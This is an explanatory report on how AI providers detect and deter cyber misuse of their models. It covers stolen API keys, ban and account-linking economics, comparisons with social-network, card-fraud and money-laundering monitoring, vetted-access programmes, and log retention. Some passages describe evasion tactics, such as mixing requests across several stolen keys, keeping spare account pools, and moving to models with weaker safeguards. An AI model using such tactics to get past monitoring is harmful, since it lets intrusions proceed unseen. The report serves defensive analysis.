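### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

Looking for signs of a false identity doesn't help detect the misuse of a stolen account, because the account is genuine. Software that uses Claude through the API identifies its customer by sending an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name and at their expense.

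The ShinyHunters affiliates, the data thieves in Anthropic's September report, collected such keys while breaking into other companies. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity service. The group also kept attacking a non-profit it had already broken into. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own.

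According to Anthropic, attackers can sell stolen keys, use them for free computing, and hide behind the real owner. Hiding behind the owner is the most troublesome for monitoring, because the account has a real company's name, a valid payment method and perhaps years of honest use. A monitor that treats a good history as evidence of innocence will count the victim's behaviour in the thief's favour.

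A sudden increase in use may reveal a stolen key, but only if the rightful owner doesn't use it much. If a company averages 100,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 10,000, an attacker's 2,000 extra requests are a fifth of a standard deviation, too small an increase to notice. For a small business that averages 500 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, the same 2,000 requests are an increase of 40 standard deviations.

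A new network address is also ambiguous, because businesses open offices, hire contractors and move software to other servers. The content of the requests is usually more informative. A request to copy passwords from a server stands out if the key belongs to a recipe app. It is harder to spot at a software company, where hundreds of employees may be debugging servers and testing logins on the same day. The worst case is a security firm's key, because the firm's own work looks like hacking and the provider may have loosened its safeguards for the firm.

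The activist in the same report searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys to steal, then used a tool that rotated requests among several of them, mixing the requests with the owners' own traffic. Each owner's account would have shown only part of the campaign, so even a monitor that kept a long history of each account would have had an incomplete record.

The provider also has to respond more carefully once it detects the misuse. Banning the account would punish the victim and might shut down a product with thousands of users. Cancelling the key and warning the owner is fairer, but the owner's software may stop working until someone installs a new key. If the thief still has access to the owner's computers, they may soon steal the new key too. Anthropic describes malicious software, disguised as AI tools, that sends attackers fresh login sessions after the victim has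 reset the old ones. Some of these credentials end up with resellers, which replace each one when it runs out.

### What a ban achieves

A simple model shows how much a ban costs an attacker. Suppose that each malicious session has an independent 20% chance of detection and that the provider bans the account at the first detection. The probability that an account lasts exactly *n* sessions is

0.8^(n−1) × 0.2

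and the average is 1/0.2 = 5 sessions. Accounts vary a great deal around this average. One in five is lost in its first session, while about one in nine survives ten sessions without detection.

The ban does not end the operation, so its value lies in the price and delay of a replacement. If *p* is the chance of detection and *c* is the cost of a new account, an operation of *N* sessions pays on average

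N × p × c

for replacements. At an invented price of $20 per account, an intrusion of 20 sessions would lead to four bans and cost the attacker $80. For comparison, one of the criminals in Anthropic's September report wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data. Doubling the detection rate to 40% would raise the bill to only $160.

Delay may be a stronger deterrent. If each replacement took two days, four bans would add eight days to the intrusion, during which the victim might notice it. But an attacker who already has a second account loses almost no time. Distillers can also spread the cost of an account over more work. At 1,150 exchanges per account, the average in Anthropic's June letter, a $20 account would add less than two cents per exchange.

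The result changes if one detection exposes other accounts. Suppose the attacker has 20 accounts, worth $400 in total. Whenever the provider detects a session, it bans the account used and has some chance of recognising each of the attacker's remaining accounts.

| Chance of exposing each remaining account | Detections until all 20 are gone | Sessions the attacker gets | Account cost per session |
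|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | $4 |
| 10% | about 11 | about 55 | $7 |
| 50% | about 4 | about 21 | $19 |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | $80 |

If a provider can link all of an attacker's accounts, it closes every one as soon as it detects any of them, so the whole stock lasts no longer than a single account would. A provider that recognises only half the remaining accounts after each detection still prevents nearly four fifths of the attacker's sessions, because each new detection gives it another chance to find the rest.

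In this model, raising the account-linking rate from 0% to 50% helps about as much as raising the detection rate from 20% to 96%. Better linking may be the more practical goal for cyber misuse, where a higher detection rate usually means many more false alarms.

The model leaves out the possibility that an attacker may have a second pool of accounts with no visible connection to the first. In the distillation campaigns, Alibaba's second pool evidently survived the ban on the first, at least long enough to take over the traffic. Even if the provider linked all the accounts within each of two such pools, the attacker would get ten sessions on average instead of five, and could still find a third pool.

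The other problem is mistaken links. If one hacking session led a provider to close all 20,000 accounts of a large reseller, most of the people cut off would have had nothing to do with hacking, although they were using Claude through an unauthorised service. The same mistake would be much worse among genuine customers, because a false alarm about one account can shut out a whole university or company. The provider therefore needs stronger evidence to ban linked accounts than to investigate them.

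### How well the comparison with hacking holds

Distillation is in some respects easier for a provider to detect than an intrusion. A distiller needs a large and fairly systematic collection of answers, so the pattern becomes clearer as the campaign continues, but an intrusion may need only a few sessions. In the model above, an attacker who can finish in five sessions has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of never being detected, while a campaign of a thousand sessions has practically none. Methods that look for huge volumes of similar prompts would miss most small intrusions.

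Hackers can also use fewer accounts. A provider may become very good at finding networks of thousands of accounts but still fail to link three accounts that one criminal uses.

The content of an intrusion, however, is much more distinctive. Thousands of unrelated people might ask Claude to analyse data carefully, but two unrelated accounts are very unlikely to hold the same stolen password or the internal name of the same machine in a victim's network. One such match may be better evidence that accounts are linked than any number of similar prompts. Attackers who divide a long operation between sessions also have to carry information from one to the next. The Chinese-speaking espionage group in the September report saved its target lists and stolen passwords in files so that its agents could resume work. Such material can reappear in the record of every session that uses it.

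Some matches have innocent explanations. A victim's security team may be working on the same machine as the intruder, and may even paste the intruder's commands into Claude to understand them. But this affects few accounts, and a human investigator could often resolve it by asking the victim.

The provider can also act on a single hacking request, whoever sent it. Zhipu tried to collect examples of Fable solving hacking problems, and Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because the cyber safeguards interfered too much. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. New accounts would not have helped, because the classifiers would have blocked the same requests from any account.

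Details specific to an intrusion, such as passwords, machine names and malware, are most useful after the first alert, when investigators know which ones to search for. In the GTG-1002 case, one alert led Anthropic to the group's other accounts. By the time investigators search, the attacker may already have the data, but a search of earlier sessions can still reveal victims who need a warning and accounts that the attacker has not yet used up.

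## What social networks and banks have learned about detecting abuse

Social networks and banks searched for abuse among huge numbers of honest customers long before AI companies did. Social networks remove fake accounts, card issuers stop payments made with stolen cards, and banks report customers who may be laundering money. The three differ greatly in how much they learn about the abuse they miss, and so in how well they can measure their performance.

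### Why Meta's 99.9% is not a detection rate

Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. Meta calls this share its proactive rate.

The proactive rate looks like recall, but it leaves out every fake account that Meta never found. Let *P* be the number of fake accounts that a network finds by itself, *R* the number it removes after a user's report, and *M* the number it misses. Then

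proactive rate = P / (P + R)

recall = (P + R) / (P + R + M)

Suppose a network removes 999 fake accounts on its own initiative and one after a report. Its proactive rate is 99.9%, no matter how many others it missed. Its recall is 100% if it missed none and 10% if it missed 9,000.

The proactive rate can also rise when detection has not improved. *R* counts only the reports that lead to a removal, so a network that ignored every report would have a rate of 100%. The rate also depends on how often users report abuse, and they have more reason to report a fraudulent advertisement, which has victims, than a fake account, which usually bothers nobody in particular. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a proactive rate of 92% for the 159 million scam advertisements that the company removed in 2025, so about 13 million came down only after someone reported them. Meta may be worse at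 detecting scam advertisements than fake accounts, or people may report them more often.

An AI company's proactive rate (the share of detected abuse that the company found before an outsider reported it) would still be useful, because the main hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report don't show whether the company's own systems or an outsider first noticed the attacker.

The number of removals is also hard to interpret. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out the millions of sign-up attempts that the company blocks every day, so a better sign-up filter would lower the published count. TikTok's American business publishes figures for both removed accounts and blocked sign-ups. In the second quarter of 2026, it removed more than 14 million fake accounts and prevented the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts, according to *TikTok US shares second-quarter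 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### The fake accounts that remain

Meta also estimates how many fake accounts it has failed to remove, which is much closer to what we need to know. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Between the same two quarters, the number of fake accounts it acted against rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion. Someone who saw only that second increase might have concluded that the problem was shrinking, even though the share of fake accounts that remained had grown.

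A very effective filter can leave a large number of fake accounts in place if the few that pass it survive for a long time. In a steady state,

accounts present = new accounts per day × average lifetime in days

The 1.1 billion removals amount to about 12 million a day. If Meta removed 95% of new fake accounts within minutes, 600,000 a day would get through. If Facebook has two billion daily users and 5% are fake, that is 100 million fake accounts, and the accounts that got through would need to last only about 167 days on average to sustain that number. The 95% is invented, but Meta does say it often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation.

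Not all the remaining accounts do harm. Meta counts a personal profile made for a business or a pet as fake, and it gives priority to accounts that seek to cause harm. The 5% therefore doesn't show how many scammers or propagandists remain.

Sampling of this kind would take an AI company far more work, because malicious sessions are much rarer than fake accounts. When 5% of active accounts are fake, a reviewer finds one in every 20 accounts checked, on average. In the earlier invented example, a reviewer would find one malicious session in about every 99,000 unflagged sessions checked.

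### How often Meta removes the wrong thing

Meta has recently begun to publish its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) introduced the figure as a measure of mistaken removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures cover all kinds of content, so the precision for fake accounts may be quite different.

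Meta also states that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. About 9% of Facebook's removals were wrong, but both figures can be true because removals are a small part of the hundreds of billions of posts that people make in a quarter. Even 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million mistakes. An AI company can similarly have a low false-positive rate across all sessions and still frequently interrupt security workers.

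*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI moderation was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. An automated appeal that resembles the system that imposed the ban will tend to repeat its mistake, so it can correct errors only if it uses different evidence or a better method.

Meta relaxed its moderation in January 2025 to make fewer mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that wrongful removals fell, but that removals in some categories also fell by as much as half and Meta found less of the offending content before users did. Removals of hateful posts dropped from 7.4 million to 3.4 million in a year.

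Meta reported that the amount of rule-breaking content stayed about the same for most types of violation even after it loosened enforcement. Many of the earlier removals may have been mistakes or made little difference, or the estimates may have been too rough to show a change. An AI company that loosens its safeguards faces the same uncertainty, usually without any estimate of how much misuse remains.

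### Tests with bought accounts

Outsiders have also tested the networks by buying fake activity and waiting to see what happens to it. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga have done this since 2019. In the latest test, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, proceeded as follows between September and November 2025:

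1. They created 28 accounts of their own on seven networks and published 126 harmless posts.
2. They paid ten commercial sellers for followers, likes, comments, views and shares.
3. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered this activity.
4. Five weeks after the purchase, they checked which of these accounts still existed.
5. They reported a sample of the survivors and checked again five days later.

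All the accounts came from sellers, so the researchers knew that essentially all of them were fake. The share that disappeared is therefore a reasonable estimate of recall over five weeks for accounts of this kind.

| Network | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Price of a fake account, in euro cents |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 11.6 |
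| Facebook | 39% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 7.2 |

Facebook removed 39% of the sellers' fake accounts during roughly the same months in which Meta reported a proactive rate of 99.9%. The two figures are compatible because the proactive rate excludes accounts that Facebook missed, and because the sellers' accounts had already survived Facebook's strict early checks. When the researchers tried to create accounts automatically, Facebook suspended the accounts at once. If early checks stopped 95% of fake accounts and later ones removed 39% of the rest, Facebook would stop 1 − 0.05 × 0.61 ≈ 97% in total, leaving about 3% for buyers of fake activity.

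Cyber misuse may work the same way. A provider could catch a large share of everyone who ever attempts misuse, because clumsy attackers are easy to catch, but a much smaller share of those who have learned to avoid the early checks.

User reports helped less than one might expect. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of the accounts that the researchers reported, the highest share of any network, and X removed 2.5%. X had already removed most of the accounts by then, so those left to report were probably the hardest to recognise. The results were still better than in NATO StratCom COE's 2019 test, in which more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active three weeks later.

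TikTok responded to individual leads better than its overall result suggests. After the researchers shared some of the manipulated posts with TikTok, it removed the fake activity on those posts, but similar activity on the others stayed up. The company could evidently recognise the activity when told about it, so its weakness was finding it unprompted.

Removing an account doesn't always undo what was done with it. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts, but about 70% of the fake activity that researchers had bought there was still online after four weeks. Banning an AI account has the same limitation.

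### Card fraud and the customers who report it

Card issuers can learn which frauds they missed from customers who check their statements, a source of information that social networks mostly lack. A typical issuer scores each payment for fraud risk as it arrives and approves or declines it within seconds. If a fraudulent payment gets through, the customer often notices the charge and disputes it, and the issuer can use that payment to improve its software. Some customers overlook small charges and others dispute genuine ones, but the issuer still learns about a large part of its mistakes within weeks.

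These reports make it possible to publish meaningful fraud rates. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, criminals stole €1.3 billion through card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of all card payments. Roughly one card payment in 6,700 (about 0.015%) was fraudulent.

However, a fraud rate doesn't show what share of fraud attempts issuers missed, because it divides successful fraud by all payments. An issuer that stops nine frauds out of ten has the same fraud rate as one that stops none but faces a tenth as many attempts. The rate does measure the damage that remains, which is what most customers care about. No AI company publishes a comparable figure for hacking.

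Better feedback hasn't made card fraud disappear. Fraud made up 0.026% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2022 and 0.031% in the second half of 2024, with somewhat higher figures in between. Criminals learn too, so a steady rate may mean issuers are improving about as fast as the criminals are.

The strongest sign of progress comes from identity checks. European law often requires strong customer authentication, which means customers must confirm a payment in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The EBA found that card payments had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones when the other party was outside the EEA, where these checks may not apply. Part of this gap may have other causes, because payments abroad differ from domestic ones in many ways. Among bank transfers, payments with strong authentication even had more fraud than those without it,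 probably because banks apply it to the riskiest payments.

Strong authentication also can't stop a criminal who persuades the real customer to pay. Such manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The value of transfer fraud rose by 24% in a year, while card fraud rose by 4%. An AI provider has a similar problem when a verified customer lies about having permission to test a server.

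Card companies also have a financial reason to catch fraud. In 2024, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud, and payment companies or others bore the rest. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. When an AI provider misses a hacker, most of the loss falls on a victim who may never have been its customer. The provider may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, but it doesn't automatically cover the loss.

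### What a wrongly declined payment costs

Card issuers get good feedback about the fraud they miss, because customers dispute the charges, but weaker feedback about their false alarms. When an issuer declines a genuine payment, the shop may lose a sale and the customer may be left without a way to pay, yet the issuer often never learns of its mistake. The customer may use another card or give up, and neither creates a record comparable to a disputed charge.

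False alarms can cost more than the fraud they prevent, even when the software stops most of it. Suppose an issuer handles a million payments, including 200 attempted frauds of €110 each. Its software stops 160 of the frauds (80%), worth €17,600, but also declines 0.5% of the genuine payments, or about 5,000. If half of these customers abandon their purchase, and each sale would have earned the shop €10, the shops lose €25,000.

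The shops bear that loss, but the issuer chooses the threshold. Security workers are in a similar position when an AI provider blocks them, since the provider benefits from a cautious setting and the worker loses time. But a shopper can usually clear up a mistaken decline with a message or a phone call, because the bank knows how to reach its customer and only has to ask whether they made the purchase. Asking the equivalent question wouldn't help an AI provider, because an attacker and a penetration tester would both say they made the request.

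### Money-laundering alerts

Money laundering disguises the origin of criminal money, for instance by moving it through several accounts. Nobody disputes a laundered payment, because the customer wanted it to go through, the bank lost nothing, and the victim of the original crime doesn't know which accounts the money passed through.

American banks look for money laundering in steps much like those AI companies use to look for misuse. Software raises an alert, an employee reviews it, and if the activity still looks suspicious, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with a bureau of the US Treasury. Police and other agencies can then use the report in an investigation.

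In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed its industry to learn whether banks' monitoring for suspicious activity helped law enforcement. Its report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, is now old but remains a rare attempt to follow alerts to their outcome. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the surveyed banks generated about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. The Bank Policy Institute later wrote that only about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

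| Stage in 2017 | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that banks reviewed | About 16 million | 100% |
| Suspicious activity reports | About 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports with known follow-up | About 26,000 | 0.16% |

On these figures, banks reviewed about 625 alerts for each report that drew a response. The banks in the survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or roughly $94,000 per report with known follow-up. The last figure overstates the cost of each useful report because the money also paid for other duties, such as filing more than five million routine reports.

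The 4% does not measure the system's precision, because an investigator may use a report without telling the bank, and a report that nobody acts on may still describe a real crime. The banks also had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful.

Official evidence is more favourable. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% of them had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and they most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects. This is consistent with the banks' figure, because most investigators can use some reports even if most reports go unused.

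The two surveys together suggest that a weak alert can be worth keeping even when it doesn't justify immediate action. A name in an old report may become important when the police find it in another case. Similarly, a weak alert might help an AI provider link an account to an attacker discovered months later, if the provider still has the record.

Banks learned little from this because few of the results reached them. In 2018, Greg Baer complained to the US Senate on the banks' behalf that bank examiners, not law enforcement, graded the banks' performance (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). The examiners didn't know about the banks' successes, so they looked at things they could count, such as alerts and reports. A bank graded this way looks better if it files more reports, even if the additional ones are useless. A regulator who judged AI companies by their number of flags or bans would encourage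 the same behaviour.

### How cyber misuse compares

Companies that monitor AI models for cyber misuse, like banks that look for money laundering, get poor feedback on whether their judgments were right. A single missed case of cyber misuse can also do far more harm than a fake account or a fraudulent card payment usually does.

| | Fake accounts | Card fraud | Money laundering | Cyber misuse of AI |
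|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback about misses | Some, from sampling and user reports | Good, from disputed charges | Scarce | Scarce |
| Past examples | Hundreds of millions or more each quarter | Millions of payments a year | Many reports, few with a known outcome | Far fewer, many of them synthetic |
| Can the harm be reversed? | Partly, by deleting what the accounts did | Often, by a refund | Sometimes, if authorities find the money | Rarely, once data is stolen |
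| Cost of a new identity | Often a few cents | The price of stolen card details | The cost of another account or company | A new account or a stolen key |
| Harm from one miss | Usually tiny | Usually limited by the card's spending limit | Small to very large | Nothing to a major intrusion |

Hacking victims often discover the break-in eventually, whereas most laundered payments are never discovered. But break-ins rarely leave proof of which AI model the attacker used, so the company whose monitoring missed the misuse seldom learns of it. If incident responders routinely passed evidence to AI providers, the providers could get feedback more like what banks get on card fraud.

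**Past examples.** Large numbers of known cases let a company measure small changes in performance. If a detector catches 90% of *n* independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 cases and 0.6 with 10,000. If the average card fraud were €100, €1.3 billion of fraud in a year would be 13 million cases. Guru and colleagues' study of banned hackers covered 832 accounts. AI companies can use synthetic attacks when they have too few real cases, but these were a poor substitute for real sessions in training the Iris probe.

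A bank can return money to a customer's account, and a social network can delete fake likes, but nobody can prove that every copy of a stolen file is gone. The timing of an alert therefore matters much more in cyber misuse than in card fraud, where a bank that detects a theft the next day can often still reverse most of the harm.

The University of Cambridge tracks the cost of passing the text-message check for a fake account on more than 500 websites and apps. The price can be as low as eight cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025). An AI account that can do serious work usually needs a means of payment too, so it is more like the advertising accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought. Those cost considerably more than ordinary fake accounts but were still affordable. The researchers left VKontakte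 out of the advertising test because it required complex identity checks based on government records. Such checks can evidently put off some buyers, although they wouldn't stop an attacker who steals a real customer's key.

A single missed intrusion can do more harm than a missed fake account or stolen card because the damage has no comparable limit. One fake account may add a few likes to a post, and a criminal with a stolen card can usually spend no more than the card allows. The attack on ConnectWise's backup service opened the way to more than 2,250 customers' systems.

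### How layers raise an attacker's costs

The older systems give some reason for optimism because several imperfect checks can work well together. A social network can stop a fake account at sign-up, detect it within minutes, find its links to other accounts later, or remove it after a report. If each of four checks independently stops half of all attempts, 0.5⁴ = 6.25% get through, and an attacker needs an average of 16 attempts per success.

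The checks on social networks also seem to be improving. In tests by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues and their predecessors, the average share of fake accounts removed after five weeks was 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022, 13% in 2024 and 50.4% in 2025. The 2025 average is still about 50% without Bluesky, which was new to the test that year. Sellers also delivered their fake activity more slowly, with about 76.5% arriving within three days, compared with 96% a year earlier. Fake accounts became more expensive on every network the researchers could compare with 2024.

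AI companies already combine checks in this way. They screen accounts, run probes and classifiers, and investigate afterwards. They can also learn from each attack they find. On the optimistic view, each success will take attackers more and more effort, and those with little skill or money will give up.

How much this helps depends on what a success is worth to the attacker. At eight cents per attempt, 16 attempts cost $1.28, which could ruin someone who sells likes for a fraction of a cent each. The researchers estimated that one seller, apparently Russian, took in only about $265,000 in two years. At the $20 per AI account assumed earlier, 16 attempts would cost $320, which is trivial for a criminal who hopes to sell a victim's data for more than $1 million.

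The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently, and they often don't. A stolen account, for example, can get an attacker past several checks at once.

The price of a standard package of fake activity fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte in 2025, even though fake accounts on all three had become more expensive. Sellers may have found ways to get more use out of each account. Attackers who use AI models could respond to better detection in the same way, by doing more with each account before they lose it.

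### When a small remainder is too much

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that none of these industries has eliminated abuse. Fake accounts still make up around 5% of Facebook's daily users. Card companies treat a fraud rate of about 0.03% as a cost of doing business, because the losses are numerous, fairly small and predictable enough to budget for. Banks continue to move an unknown amount of criminal money. Each industry tolerates the abuse that would be too expensive or disruptive to remove.

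A similar remainder may be unacceptable for AI models that can help carry out severe attacks. Suppose that 10,000 malicious operations use a model in a year and that ten of them could cause very serious harm. If monitoring stops each operation in time with an independent probability *r*, the chance that at least one of the ten gets past it is

1 − r^10

If a monitoring system has a 99% chance of catching each dangerous operation, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is about 10%. If it has a 90% chance of catching each one, that figure rises to 65%. Either system would look excellent by the standards of a social network, and its overall detection rate would hardly change whether or not the ten dangerous operations were among the misses.

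The real chance could be higher, since the groups capable of the worst attacks are probably also better than average at avoiding detection. A provider that improved mainly by catching more amateurs would report a rising detection rate while the risk of the worst attacks stayed the same. A card issuer has less reason to worry about this, because even a skilled thief usually can't take more than the card's limit.

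An operation that the monitor misses can still fail, because the target has its own defences. Most of GTG-1002's attempted intrusions failed. If targets independently stopped 80% of the operations that a monitor with 90% recall missed, each dangerous operation would have a 2% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success among ten would fall from 65% to 18%.

The experience of social networks and banks therefore gives much more reason to expect monitoring to catch common, low-value misuse than rare, severe attacks. People who use a model to produce crude malware gain little from each new account, give the provider many similar examples to learn from, and often do damage that victims can repair. A state espionage group can afford hundreds of accounts and may need only one to work for a few hours.

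## Vetted access to the strongest models

Vetted access lets a provider catch some attackers when they apply. The provider then blocks fewer requests from approved users, so an attacker who gets access anyway faces fewer obstacles, and catching them depends more on monitoring.

### How Anthropic has released Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of Mythos under Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for securing important software. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the programme grew to about 200 organisations in June. The new partners included power, water and telecommunications companies. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's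 *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Mythos 5 succeeded the preview on 9 June. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that the partners' version of the model "runs without cyber safeguards". The classifiers that block Fable's users therefore could not stop a Glasswing partner from building an exploit.

Access then widened in two ways. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns flaws and suggested fixes but doesn't let them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. In October, Anthropic nevertheless gave direct access to Mythos to members of its Cyber Verification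 Program, which had previously offered looser safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models.

### Who qualifies and what stays blocked

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
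| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building offensive tools, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID. A company's red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, must provide evidence of the company's security programme and its testers' skill. A small testing firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether anyone could compel an applicant to hand over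 its access.

Most of this evidence shows who applicants are and whether they are competent, but it is much weaker evidence of their honesty. The two higher tiers also require background checks on staff, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's word that it has done them.

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic's safeguards team told a member in a September email, which Fintable (2026) reproduces, that requests to develop ransomware would stay blocked too.

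For much other hacking work, Anthropic monitors approved users instead of blocking them. Fable's classifiers should stop anyone who tries to write an exploit. A member with Red Team Access may write one, and Anthropic can only look for signs that the target's owner hasn't agreed to the test. Members still run into some of the false alarms that led defenders to ask for exemptions.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

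OpenAI launched a similar programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May it had three levels of access to GPT-5.5. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary model refuses a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. With trusted access, the model writes the demonstration but won't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for penetration testers and similar specialists, will do both.

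The example request names a website but includes no evidence that its owner agreed to a test, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting the user beforehand and monitoring what the user does. For members with the middle level of access, OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

The companies differ most in how they want to choose members. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and OpenAI plans to automate approval using objective criteria such as identity checks. Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers and reviews top-tier applicants in depth. OpenAI's approach should reach more small defenders, but a dishonest applicant would probably pass an automated identity check more easily than an in-depth review.

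OpenAI has been slower to relax blocking on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. It blocked exploit creation at launch and promised trusted users access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants it has admitted, refused or removed. OpenAI announced in April that it aimed to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic discloses only that high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access past the planned two weeks. The number of members removed for misuse would be the most useful figure, although a low number could mean either that few members misuse their access or that Anthropic fails to detect it when they do.

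### Checking permission instead of recognising hacking

A monitor can treat hacking by ordinary users as a warning sign. But nearly every session at a penetration-testing firm involves hacking, so the monitor has to detect work the firm doesn't have permission to do, such as an attack on a company that isn't a client.

Vetted access makes human review practical because there are few users to monitor. Suppose vetted testers run 10,000 sessions a month, one of which attacks an unauthorised target. A detector that flags any hacking would flag all 10,000. Another detector compares each session with a list of permitted targets, catches 90% of unauthorised attacks, and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. Its precision is still below 1%, but it raises only about 100 false alarms a month, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm can check them all in just over eight hours.

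Anthropic already asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to use a monitor of this kind. They give the monitor the scope of the exercise, and it stops the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope. Anthropic is preparing similar guidance for partners with access to Mythos. Its published requirements for in-house red teams include confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but not a list of targets for Anthropic. Without a list, the monitor has to guess from the session whether the user has permission.

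### Four premises

The case for relaxing blocking and relying on monitoring depends on four premises:

1. The provider sees the activity.
2. It recognises the activity as harmful.
3. It does so in time to prevent the damage.
4. It can then end the attacker's access.

All four premises have to be true of the same attack. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, monitoring has a 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% chance of stopping the attack. At 95% each, the chance is 81%. If any one premise is unlikely to be true, monitoring will probably fail even if the other three are nearly certain.

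### Whether the provider sees the activity

The strongest support for this premise is that a hosted model has to receive every request it answers, so automated checks can run on all of them. Offline review also needs stored records, and some business customers' contracts rule out storing them.

Anthropic changed this for its strongest models when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the policy that took effect on 9 June:

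- Anthropic or its cloud partner keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offers the models.
- Software then deletes them, unless safety systems have flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.
- Anthropic's staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, for example after an automated flag.
- A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

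Anthropic justifies the policy by pointing to attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Thirty days of records would have covered the two weeks or less between GTG-1002's first confirmed attack and its detection. But if an attacker waits more than 30 days between steps, investigators may no longer have records of the earlier ones. Deletion also removes evidence that seemed harmless at the time but might have become useful months later, as old reports sometimes do in money-laundering cases.

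Many companies in regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Rules may also restrict who can read legally privileged documents or reports on drug safety. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also raises a concern about government, describing safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as "adjacent concepts".

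Anthropic replied that it never trains models on business customers' data without permission, and in September it announced a redesign called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. Under the new system, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software still analyses them for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

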